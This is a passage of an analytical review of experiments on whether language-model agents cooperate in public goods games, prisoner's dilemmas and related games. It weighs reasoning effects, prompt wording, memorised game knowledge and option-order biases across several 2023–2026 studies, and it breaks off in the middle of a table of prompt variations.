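Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 *Nature* article by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak. Rand and his colleagues reported that people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to cooperate, and concluded that people may cooperate by intuition and become selfish when they reflect.

That conclusion has held up poorly. Li and Shirado call it debated and cite work on both sides, including a 2016 paper by Valerio Capraro and Giorgia Cococcioni that found extreme time pressure makes people more selfish. Twenty-one laboratories repeated one of the original experiments in 2017, in which some people had to decide quickly and others had to wait. Average contributions hardly differed between the two groups when the analysis included everyone assigned to them. Among people who kept to the time limits,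 those under pressure contributed more, but many people had missed the deadline, and those who met it may have been more cooperative to begin with.

Even if the human effect were secure, it would be weak evidence about language models. GPT-4o took 1.9 seconds on average and o1 took 25.9, but that difference reflects how much text the models produced and doesn't show that either resisted an impulse. Li and Shirado suggest that post-training with human feedback favours cooperative answers, which would account for the "spontaneous giving". They attribute the "calculated greed" to reasoning techniques that researchers first developed to beat people at poker, where one player can win only what another loses. This second suggestion is much more speculative, since a model can use a technique developed for poker without adopting a poker player's aims.

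### Does the gap persist in newer models?

All the models above date from 2024 or early 2025. Comparisons published in 2026 show a smaller gap, or none. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, three pairs of models played ten cooperation games, three of them public goods games. With thinking switched on, cooperation fell from 39.8 to 39.3 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5 to 26.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model in its pair, cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3 (36.6 per cent compared with 31.0). The company that made a model explained more of the variation than whether the model reasoned. But the standard models also wrote text while they decided, so these pairs compare more reasoning with less, whereas Li and Shirado compared reasoning with almost none.

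Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 models with published weights in six games, including a public goods game. They scored each result from 0, the best outcome for the group, to 1, the outcome when everyone plays selfishly. Reasoning versions of models scored 0.02 higher on average, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.11. Instructions to think step by step changed the score by 0.003, with a much narrower interval. Kumar and colleagues note that this differs from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' finding, but their own estimates pool all six games, so a difference confined to public goods games could have been lost in the average.

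The newest comparison, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), tested three older non-reasoning models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) and three newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. Before the game, the models were told whether their partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation. The partner was a program that played either generously or extortionately, and after each round the models saw a picture of its face. A cooperative partner looked joyful after mutual cooperation and regretful after exploiting the model, and a competitive one did the reverse.

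The reasoning models cooperated 52 to 57 per cent of the time, no less than the older models, which ranged from 43 per cent (GPT-4o) to 57 per cent (Claude 3.5). They responded mainly to what the partner did, cooperating 91 per cent of the time with a generous partner and 18 per cent with an extortionate one. They also cooperated more with partners of good reputation (62 per cent) than with those of bad reputation (42 per cent). The older models cooperated more when the partner's face looked cooperative, but among the reasoning models only Gemini 3 showed a clear overall effect of the face.

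De Melo and colleagues warn that the two groups of models differ in training data, size and safety training as well as in reasoning. It is also unclear which models count as reasoning models, since *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* lists Gemini 3 among the models without thinking. Still, the results show that models don't always become less cooperative as they learn to reason.

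### Three ways to read the gap

One interpretation is that reasoning reveals a selfish aim the model already had. GPT-4o would then have always aimed to earn points for itself, and contributed only because it had not worked out that keeping them would earn it more. If so, the cooperation of non-reasoning models is a mistake and not evidence of kindness, or even of a kind habit.

De Melo and colleagues found direct evidence that the older models misjudged payoffs. They added a harmony game, in which cooperation earns a player more whatever the partner does and is also best for both. Selfish and altruistic agents alike should always cooperate in it. The older models did so only about 60 per cent of the time, often because they were trying to match their partner's last choice, while the reasoning models always cooperated. Someone who sees only the older models' choices in the prisoner's dilemma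 might wrongly credit them with a willingness to sacrifice, when they often failed to identify which option was the sacrifice.

But if better understanding exposed a selfish aim, reasoning models should behave selfishly wherever they can. DeepSeek-R1 does not fit this, because it gives gifts and lowers its own payoff to punish others. The newer models' refusal to cooperate with extortionate partners does not fit either, since extortion strategies are designed to make cooperation the most profitable reply. The models may not have discovered this in 20 rounds, but people also turn down unfair deals even when accepting would earn them more.

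Another reading is that reasoning overrides a habit absorbed in training. The non-reasoning models would then have a real but shallow tendency to cooperate. Someone who returns a lost wallet only when she has no time to think has a good reflex, but we would hesitate to call her honest. This reading fits GPT-4o, which contributed less as it wrote more reasoning steps. It also fits some of the results in *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which had seven models play repeated games of up to 500 rounds. Cooperation often declined when the prompt included more of the game's history, and in many cases it declined less if the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

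However, the content of the reasoning seems to matter more than the amount. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small model, on passages of reasoning about long-term benefits in a public goods game. With 80 rounds of history in the prompt, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in four different games. Since 98 per cent of the passages ended in cooperation, the model may have learned the choice along with the reasoning. The agents were also told that another round would follow with a probability of 99 per cent and that they should maximise their long-term reward, so thinking ahead gave them a selfish reason to cooperate.

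The third reading is that training in reasoning teaches models to treat a prompt as a problem with a correct answer, which for a social dilemma they take from game theory. A model could then write "defect" for the same reason it writes the solution to an equation. This reading would explain why GPT-4o added self-interest to a prompt that didn't mention it. It would also explain some behaviour that makes no sense as selfishness. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a setting in which agents could help one another at no cost and unconditional cooperation was better than any form of trade. OpenAI's o3 still planned to use something another agent needed as "a great bargaining chip", as if it were in a market.

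If models are solving a problem, a small change to the problem should change their answer. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports that several small reasoning models put immediate payoffs first in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but reciprocated cooperation more reliably after a brief reminder to maximise their total payoff across rounds. A model that already aimed for the highest total and reasoned well would not have needed the reminder. But small models may reason badly, so the result does not rule out a selfish aim.

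On this reading, the gap shows little about the motives of non-reasoning models. GPT-4o may have answered what a considerate participant would do, while o1 may have answered what game theory recommends, and neither would have had anything to gain from the points.

This third reading explains most of the evidence, and an overridden habit is a plausible additional explanation for GPT-4o. Neither easily explains why Claude 3.7 Sonnet still contributed in 93 of 100 trials with extended thinking. A moral motive could explain why it kept cooperating after reflection, but so could a norm that training had built into both its reasoning and its quick answers.

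## Do agents stop cooperating when it stops paying?

An agent that cooperates only for its own gain should stop once cooperation no longer benefits it, whether or not it reflects first. An experimenter can test this by making the game likely to end soon, by increasing what the agent gives up to cooperate until no later favour can make up for it, or by announcing the last round. Pal and colleagues tried all three on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5 played most like a calculating agent, and Claude hardly changed its behaviour. Neither result shows whether the motive is moral, because some of the tests don't quite reach the point where cooperation stops benefiting the agent, and one passes that point but also removes the moral reason to cooperate.

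### A strategy in five questions

Pal and colleagues asked each model for its first move, and then for its next move after each of the four possible results of the previous round. They put each question 50 times, with the neutral labels L and R for the two options. The table gives the number of times each model cooperated:

| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After only the other defected | After only the model defected | After both defected | Closest named strategy |
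|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | win-stay-lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | between Forgiver and win-stay-lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | generous tit-for-tat |

All five models kept cooperating after both players had cooperated, and only Llama ever cooperated straight after a partner had exploited it. The models differed most after exploiting a partner themselves. Claude and Llama went back to cooperating, while Gemini and GPT-4o nearly always exploited the partner again, which Pal and colleagues describe as showing "no remorse".

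The counts are weaker evidence than they look, because Pal and colleagues chose settings that make the models answer almost the same way every time. Fifty identical answers are closer to one observation than to 50.

Claude's apparent remorse also depends on how much history the prompt contains. In another version, Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds instead of one. Claude returned to cooperation in all 50 trials when it had just exploited a partner who had exploited it the round before, but it defected again in all 50 when it had exploited the partner after a round of mutual cooperation. Someone who felt sorry would be more likely to make amends after the unprovoked defection. Claude seems instead to have based its choice on whether the two sides were even.

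GPT-5's answers in this version look more like a sense of fairness. It never cooperated when the partner had exploited it right after a round of mutual cooperation. It cooperated in 46 of 50 trials when it had exploited the partner first and the partner had then exploited it back, as if it accepted the retaliation. A self-interested player also has reason to accept retaliation, because doing so ends a feud in which both sides lose points.

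### A game that may end soon

To test whether the prospect of future rounds affected the models' cooperation, Pal and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that the interaction had a 1, 10, 20 or 50 per cent chance of ending after each round. The next table shows how often the models cooperated, out of 50 trials, when that chance was 1 per cent and when it was 50 per cent. It leaves out the case where only the other player had defected in the previous round, because no model cooperated then.

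| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After only the model defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 → 50 | 50 → 50 | 50 → 50 | 50 → 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 → 10 | 50 → 44 | 3 → 0 | 24 → 6 |
| GPT-4o | 50 → 50 | 50 → 50 | 0 → 0 | 17 → 13 |
| GPT-5 | 50 → 49 | 50 → 50 | 43 → 9 | 50 → 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 → 50 | 50 → 50 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less when the game was likely to end soon, as a strategic agent should. Gemini became less likely to open with cooperation, and GPT-5 to restore it. The size of Gemini's change is uncertain because the supplement is inconsistent. At the highest stopping probability, it reports that Gemini opened with cooperation in 10 of 50 trials, but its estimated strategies imply 23. The supplement's figures for GPT-4o after mutual defection also conflict.

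Claude and Llama ignored how likely the game was to end, but Llama did react to the added sentence saying that it might. Llama often forgave defections without that sentence but played grim trigger with it, even when the chance of stopping was only 1 per cent and the game would last 100 rounds on average. An agent weighing the length of the game would hardly have changed its strategy at 1 per cent and then left it the same at 50. According to Pal and colleagues, GPT-4 reacted even more strongly in the supplementary tests by Akata and colleagues, where it defected in every round if the prompt mentioned any chance of the game ending.

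The test did not show that Claude and Llama were cooperating for reasons other than gain, because it never made the continuation probability low enough. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a selfish player can do at least as well by cooperating as by defecting once that probability reaches 1/2. The four versions used 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, so none fell below the threshold. Llama's grim trigger was an equilibrium in all four, so a perfectly selfish player matched with a copy of itself would have had no reason to change it. A continuation probability of 0.2 would have been a better test, because defecting would then have scored more even against a grim-trigger partner.

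Claude's strategy is harder to defend as self-interest. Forgiver answers a defection by defecting once and then offers cooperation again. A partner who always defects therefore earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which adds up to (5 + δ)/(1 − δ²) points on average, where δ is the continuation probability. A partner who always cooperates earns 3/(1 − δ). The defector's advantage works out at

2/(1 + δ).

When δ is 0.99, an opponent who exploits Claude gains about 1 point on top of 300, so there is little reason to do it. When δ is 0.5, the gain is 1.3 points on top of 6. A self-interested player who expected shrewd opponents would become less forgiving as the game got shorter, but Claude did not become less forgiving.

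Whether this lost Claude points depends on its opponents. Pal and colleagues entered the five models' strategies in 15 tournaments, each based on a different version of the game, and Claude's strategy won 12 of them. Its opponents nearly always started by cooperating and kept cooperating, so they rarely exploited its forgiveness. An agent aiming for points and expecting such opponents could have chosen Forgiver and kept it unchanged.

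Gemini and GPT-5 adjusted in the direction that theory predicts, but none of their strategies was an equilibrium once the prompt mentioned a stopping probability. A model can respond sensibly to incentives without playing an equilibrium strategy. The reverse is also possible, so neither property alone is a good measure of strategic reasoning.

### Raising the cost

In eleven further versions of the game, Pal and colleagues raised the cost of cooperating while keeping the benefit to the partner at 10 points. Mutual cooperation paid 10 points each and mutual defection paid x, while a lone defector got 10 + x and its partner got nothing. Whatever the partner does, a player who cooperates gives up x points and the partner gains 10. This is the donor game with b = 10 and c = x, apart from a constant added to every payoff. Against a grim-trigger partner, cooperation pays when the continuation probability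 is at least x/10. The prompt said only that the interaction would last "several rounds". Out of 50 trials, the models opened with cooperation this often:

| Cost of cooperating (x) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 8 | 50 | 24 | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| 9 | 50 | 5 | 48 | 48 | 50 |
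| 10 | 50 | 14 | 50 | 8 | 50 |

At a cost of 10, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give each player 10 points, so players gain nothing by cooperating, however long the game lasts. GPT-5 and Gemini usually defected on the first move, but Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still cooperated every time.

This is the clearest case in the study of cooperation with no prospect of gain. But it is a poor example of kindness, because the partner gains exactly what the agent loses, so someone who cared about both players equally would have no reason to prefer either option. The cooperative option was L in every version, and the prompt listed L first, so a slight preference for L could have decided the choice. Claude did respond to the higher cost, since after mutual defection it always offered cooperation again at lower costs but never at a cost of 10.

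The same feature makes GPT-5's sudden drop ambiguous. It cooperated in 48 of 50 first rounds when the cost was 9, but in only 8 of 50 when the cost was 10. A self-interested player in a long game would stop cooperating at 10, but so would a player who wanted the largest total for both, because cooperation at that cost no longer adds to the total. Gemini's earlier and more gradual decline fits the strategic explanation better, since a self-interested player gains from cooperating at a cost of 8 or 9 only if the game is likely to continue for a fairly long time.

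The game may reveal more when cooperating doesn't reduce a player's own payoff. In that version, a player's payoff depends only on what the partner does, and cooperating gives the partner 10 points. When the partner had cooperated in the previous round and the model had not, GPT-4o never cooperated in return, and Gemini did so in only 4 of 50 trials. A strategic agent would gain nothing by refusing and might provoke the partner to stop cooperating, and an agent that cared about the partner would cooperate. The two models were following win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats whatever choice earned a good payoff, even though doing so here benefited neither player. They may have picked up the rule from the literature or as a general habit.

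Four of the five models also rarely or never gave the free gift if they had given it in the previous round and the partner had not. The fifth, Llama, always gave it. All five gave every time after a round in which neither player had given. Refusing to give again after an unreturned gift can be strategic, because it may teach the partner to cooperate, but many people would also call it fair. The refusals are therefore evidence only against unconditional concern for the other player.

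### A known last round

For the games with a known ending, Pal and colleagues had the models play one another and copies of themselves, one game for each of the 15 pairings, with the full history in the prompt. When told that the interaction would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When told that it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the tenth round of all its games, and the other four models still cooperated throughout.

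Defecting only in the last round gave GPT-5 the highest score available against the other models. Nine rounds of mutual cooperation followed by one defection earned it 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, while cooperating to the end would have earned 30. Defecting in the ninth round as well would have earned 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30 against a partner that retaliated. Against its own copy, GPT-5 defected too late. Both copies defected in the tenth round and finished with 28 points, and either could have reached 30 by defecting one round earlier. GPT-5 defected when no future rounds remained, but it did not account for its partner having the same reason to defect. Human players tend to do the same before they learn to defect earlier.

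The result is based on only five games per model, played at settings that allow little variation, and it conflicts with an earlier experiment. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, each for ten rounds, and report that the agents defected more as the end approached. Both studies used GPT-4o, so differences between models cannot fully explain the conflict. The prompts also differed. For instance, Huynh and colleagues showed the agents worked examples of the payoffs in the public goods game, which may have made it easier to notice that nothing would follow the last round.

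An inconsistency in the paper weakens the evidence from its prisoner's dilemma. Huynh and colleagues write that option A is defection, but in their basic payoff table a player who chooses A while the other chooses B gets 0 and the other gets 10, which makes A the cooperative option. If the analysis followed the text and the models followed the table, a reported move towards defection was a move towards cooperation. The error may be only in the write-up. The public goods game does not have this problem, because its options were "contribute" and "keep", so it is better evidence that some agents stop cooperating when they know the game is about to end.

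*SODE*, by Jung and colleagues, reports that models can learn backward induction, which means reasoning back from the last round of a game. If a model stops cooperating in the last round after learning this, concern for its partner was probably not what had sustained its cooperation. However, the training could also have taught the model that defecting is the expected answer.

### Agents told to collect points

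Pal and colleagues did not prompt their models to maximise anything in these games, although they did give them a standing instruction to "follow specified goals". *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stated the goal in every prompt: "Your objective is to maximize your total points". Its agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

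The agents played four games. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the second was a public goods game for three players. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5, and both receive the lower number in points. If the numbers differ, the player who named the higher one also loses 2 points to the other. Each player therefore has a reason to name a number just below the other's, although the two would earn the most together by both naming 5.

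Tewolde and colleagues compared the one-shot games with versions that give selfish players a reason to cooperate. In two versions, agents met a new partner every round and saw that partner's recent record, and in one of these they also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners. In a third, agents could let a mediator decide for them, for example one that cooperates only if every player uses it. In the last, agents could agree on binding payments that depended on what each player did. The scores below are averages over the four games, scaled so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

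| Version | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with each partner's record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| New partners, with the longer record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Binding payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the one-shot games, nearly all the models almost always defected, including the version of Gemini that answered without reasoning. The exception was GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in every game except the public goods game. This is odd, because GPT-4o never cooperated in the one-shot game of Pal and colleagues, where the prompt did not tell it to maximise its points. Tewolde and colleagues asked for a probability for each option instead of a single choice. GPT-4o sometimes spread its probabilities across the options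 even after recognising that one always earned more points, so its cooperation looks more like a mistake than generosity.

Repeating the game with the same partner raised the average score from 0.07 to 0.59. The strategic explanation predicts such a rise, and the instruction stayed the same, so agents can obey a selfish goal and still cooperate a good deal. Scores under repetition varied widely across games, reaching about 0.89 in the trust game and 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma, but only 0.36 in the traveler's dilemma and 0.33 in the public goods game. Against grim-trigger partners, the threshold for cooperation is 1/2 in both the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, so the incentive to keep cooperating is equally strong. The difference between these two games probably lies in what agents expected of one another, since a single free rider in a group of three can lead the others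 to give up.

### Selection between models

Tewolde and colleagues calculated the right-hand column of the table without running further games. They started with an imaginary population split equally among the six models, then increased the share of the models that earned more over 1,000 steps (replicator dynamics). No model changed how it played. In the repeated games, models that worked well with cooperative partners earned more as the less cooperative models became rarer, and the average rose to 0.99. In the one-shot games, the same process eliminated GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, and lowered the average to 0.02.

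The calculation shows that cooperating raised a model's own payoff in one environment and lowered it in the other, but it does not show that any model cooperated because of the payoff. It uses only three runs of each combination of models, so it is better evidence of the overall direction than of which model would win.

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the continuation probability in the prisoner's dilemma. With the same partner, the agents reached 86 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation at a probability of 0.7, 77 per cent at 0.8 and 84 per cent at 0.9. They see this as consistent with the insensitivity that Pal and colleagues found, but the two results share a limitation. All three probabilities are well above the threshold of 1/2, so a selfish player who expected the partner to reciprocate had no reason to change its behaviour.

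The results with changing partners are harder to explain as strategy. When agents saw only the partner's own record, they reached 54 per cent of the possible gain at a continuation probability of 0.7, 41 per cent at 0.8 and 32 per cent at 0.9. A longer future makes a good reputation more valuable, so strategic agents should have cooperated more, if they changed at all. With the longer record there was no steady trend. There were few runs, so the fall may be partly due to chance, but it does not support the idea that the agents were cooperating strategically to build their reputations.

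### Why the two studies can both be right

Pal and colleagues found models that kept cooperating when it no longer benefited them, while Tewolde and colleagues found models that defected when there were no future rounds. The two studies largely agree on one-shot games, where three of the five models Pal and colleagues tested never cooperated and Gemini rarely did. The seemingly selfless cooperation occurred in the last of ten rounds, whereas Tewolde and colleagues never announced a last round. Their agents either had not played together before or did not know whether another round would follow. A model could defect against a stranger and still cooperate in the final round with a partner who had cooperated nine times, so no result in either study contradicts the other.

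The two studies' remaining differences are in their models and instructions. GPT-4o is the only model they share. Tewolde and colleagues tested newer versions of Claude and Gemini, told them to maximise their points and had most of them reason step by step. Pal and colleagues set no such goal and asked for a one-letter answer, although GPT-5 reasoned at high effort before answering. An instruction to maximise points might lead a model that cooperates by default to defect, but newer models might defect even without that instruction.

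Each study leaves open a question that the other's design could have answered. The defection that Tewolde and colleagues observed may be obedience to the instruction to maximise points, because their experiment has no condition without it. The last-round cooperation that Pal and colleagues observed may be a default that any interest in points would override, or an oversight by models that had to answer immediately. An experiment that combined the two designs could separate these possibilities. It would give the newer models a game announced to last ten rounds, with and without the instruction to maximise points, and include repeated games with a continuation probability well below 1/2.

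### Strangers, stakes and sacrifice

An agent that cooperates for others' sake should cooperate about as much when its partners change, because a new partner gains as much from cooperation as an old one. A strategic agent may do the same if later partners can see its record. Tewolde and colleagues prove that players who care only about their own points can sustain full cooperation with changing partners if they see long enough records and are likely enough to keep playing. Yet the agents they tested scored 0.59 with a constant partner and 0.32 or less with changing ones. A habit of returning favours to a particular partner would explain the drop, because a new partner has not yet done the agent any favours.

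Another plausible reason is that the agents had trouble using the records. They did worse when they had more information about earlier partners, and in the prisoner's dilemma they did worse with three rounds of history than with two. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had just defected. More surprisingly, they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. But partners lacked a record only in the first round, so the agents may have grown more pessimistic as the game went on rather than distrusted cooperators.

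Small open-weight models have shown the opposite pattern. In an experiment that reshuffled partners, they kept cooperating at rates above 80 per cent, while cooperation among people fell to 28.5 per cent. The models could have had a general habit of cooperating, or they could have failed to register that the partner had changed. Loyalty to a partner cannot explain the result, nor can strategy if the partners had no way of returning favours. Small models are especially likely to miss a change of partner, so the high rate is weak evidence of concern for strangers.

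Huynh and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs of their prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10 and report that this affected how much the agents cooperated. Multiplying every payoff by the same number changes none of the comparisons that matter to a strategic player. The threshold (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) is 1/2 at every scale, and the partner's benefit grows in proportion to the agent's cost. If cooperation rises with the stakes, as some payoff-scaling results suggest, the agents were reacting to something other than the balance of costs and benefits, such as a learned association between large sums and careful, responsible conduct.

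This comparison is also open to doubt because the payoffs printed for the smallest stakes don't create a dilemma. Option A pays a player more whatever the other does, and both players do best if both choose it. If the agents saw those numbers, the comparison varies the type of game as well as the stakes.

The closest thing to positive evidence of moral motive comes from a 2025 experiment on altruism in simulated societies of agents, where some agents made sacrifices that brought them nothing in return. An agent acting strategically would not do this unless it miscalculated or hoped for a return that never came. But a habit of helpfulness acquired in training would also produce this behavior, and the word "sacrifice" assumes that the agent had a stake in what it gave up.

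## Does cooperation depend on how the game is described?

Adding one sentence to a prompt can eliminate most of a model's cooperation. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points" to their neutral description of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o began defecting almost every time. The payoffs, including the partner's gain from cooperation, stayed the same.

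A model whose choices change with the wording may still care about its partner, because wording can affect a choice for several reasons. A description may resemble a famous game, so that the model reproduces what its training data says about that game. It may set a goal, or suggest a setting in which people usually compete or share. It may also mention something that should affect the choice, such as a promise. An agent with a moral motive should respond to the promise but not to whether the game is famous.

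### Recognising the game

A dispute about conventions shows how hard it is to rule out recall. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), pairs of agents repeatedly chose a name from a list. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same name and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had access only to the results of its own games, yet whole populations came to use the same name.

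Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suggest that data leakage could explain why agents settle on conventions. The models' training data includes text about coordination games, so they may have learned from it that repeating a successful choice is wise and that groups of players tend to settle on a convention. An observer could not tell whether agents were developing a convention or reproducing what they had learned about conventions from that text.

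To find out what models knew about the game, Barrie and Törnberg showed its description to 14 models ten times each and asked whether it resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would turn out. Most models recognised a coordination game and knew the best move, but fewer predicted the outcome. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a game would help, because a model can still recognise its structure. A completely new game would help, but researchers would have no earlier findings on people to compare the results with.

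Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answered this criticism of their work in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They had chosen a coordination game because all its options are equally good, so knowing the game does not tell an agent which name to pick. When they asked the models, every one assumed it was playing with a single partner. If agents in a population always repeated their first successful name, they would not reach a common convention, because different pairs first agree on different names. Small groups of committed agents could also overturn an established convention, which should not happen if the others were following the textbook advice to stick with it.

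This defence is much weaker for social dilemmas. The two options in a prisoner's dilemma are not equivalent, and the textbook advice is to defect if the game is played once and reciprocate if it continues. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede a similar problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. In their informal tests in early 2024, most models cited existing research as the basis for their choices.

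Flint Ashery and colleagues say that the models Fontana and colleagues tested on the prisoner's dilemma behaved neither like typical people nor like players who knew the game and would "simply cooperate throughout". But a player who knew the literature would not cooperate throughout, because much of it recommends retaliation. Llama 3's play in that experiment resembled grim trigger, a standard textbook strategy.

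In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) accept that models know a great deal about the game, having used one to help write their tournament code. They argue that models could not succeed against unfamiliar, partly random opponents from memory alone. However, tit-for-tat became famous for doing well against many kinds of opponents, so a player who remembered only that strategy could succeed in a new tournament without much reasoning, and would also look cooperative.

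### Making the remembered answer wrong

Researchers usually hide the game's name as a precaution. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, avoids any mention of prisons or convictions. But if a model cooperates as much as it did before the name was hidden, it may still have recognized the game. A more informative method is to change the payoffs so that the well-known answer to the original game is wrong.

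Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In one version of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, he changed the payoffs so that cooperating always earned a player more, including in the last round. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of the final rounds, even though defecting lowered its score. Three of the ten models with usable results defected at the end in this way.

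Recall explains a defection that harms the agent itself, since many texts say that players defect in the last round. Neither calculation nor concern for the partner explains it. The result also weakens the inference that GPT-5 was calculating when it defected in the tenth round of an ordinary game, because a model that had only learned to associate last rounds with defection would have done the same. Repeating Bin Tareaf's check with GPT-5 would help show whether that defection came from calculation or recall.

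Bin Tareaf made a similar change to the ultimatum game, where responders normally get nothing if they reject an offer. He gave them 40 points for rejecting, so they should have rejected any offer below 40. Only a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the one reasoning model in the group, consistently did. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, so its limit was near the level at which people typically reject offers as unfair. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorised boundary, which is not entirely convincing because Qwen3-32B had no such boundary in the standard game, where recall should have been easiest.

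He also asked the models separately whether they recognised each game, and their answers did not predict how they played. This supports the point in Flint Ashery and colleagues' reply that a model can recognise a game and still base its choices on the prompt. Barrie and Törnberg's questions therefore show that recall is possible, but not that it happened.

Some of the models' choices depended on the order of the options rather than on memory or payoffs. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two options, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1 8B. Neither morality nor self-interest gives a reason to choose an option because it is listed first. Larger models may be less susceptible, but experimenters can easily check by alternating the order, which Pal and colleagues did not do.

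The naming game had a similar flaw. In Bin Tareaf's version, five models agreed in each of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list. Much of what looked like recall of an answer was a shared response to the order of the list. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent, the models still reached agreement but needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, the minimum his measure could detect.

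### Friends, rivals and company heads

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, compared how much a game's setting and its payoffs influence the models' choices. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 four one-shot games in five settings, and ran each combination 300 times. Depending on the setting, the players were heads of state, heads of two companies, industry leaders discussing environmental policy, colleagues competing for promotion, or friends.

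The games included the prisoner's dilemma, the harmony game, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. In the harmony game, cooperating always gives a player the higher payoff. In the stag hunt, cooperating is best only if the other player also cooperates. In the snowdrift game, each player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does.

GPT-4 responded more to the payoffs. It usually cooperated in the harmony game and the stag hunt and defected in the other two. But when the game was described as being between friends, it almost always cooperated, even in the prisoner's dilemma. Llama 2 responded to both the payoffs and the setting. GPT-3.5 responded more to the setting than to the payoffs, and often defected even in the harmony game, where defecting harmed both players. GPT-3.5 had appeared fairly cooperative under Phelps and Russell's control prompts the same year, so neither experiment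 alone could establish how cooperative it generally is.

Lorè and Heydari treat the effect of the setting as a lapse in rationality, arguing that only the incentives should matter. But their settings also changed what the points meant. Models playing company heads were told to seek the largest profit for their firms, while those playing friends were told to choose the code of conduct that was best for the friendship and matched their personal values, with points as the measure. Taken literally, the payoffs made betraying a cooperative friend worth 10 points to the friendship and mutual loyalty only 5. A model that cooperated anyway may have understood the situation better than one that chose by the points alone.

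The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 associated friendship with cooperation, but not whether it was responding to a cue or acting for a reason. An experimenter could separate these by giving friends and rivals the same stated goal and varying only their relationship. All three models are now obsolete, but the same ambiguity affects experiments with newer ones.

### One added sentence

Pal and colleagues kept the setting neutral and added one of nine sentences to the prompt. They then elicited each model's strategy with the same five questions as before. The table names the strategy closest to each set of answers:

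| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | always defect | always defect | always defect | always defect | grim trigger |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | always defect | always defect | always defect | always defect | always defect |
| "Maximize your own number of points" | always defect | always defect | always defect | win-stay-lose-shift | grim trigger |
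| "Think about winning" | always defect | always defect | always defect | win-stay-lose-shift | grim trigger |
| "Play like a pro" | win-stay-lose-shift | little change | little change | little change | grim trigger |
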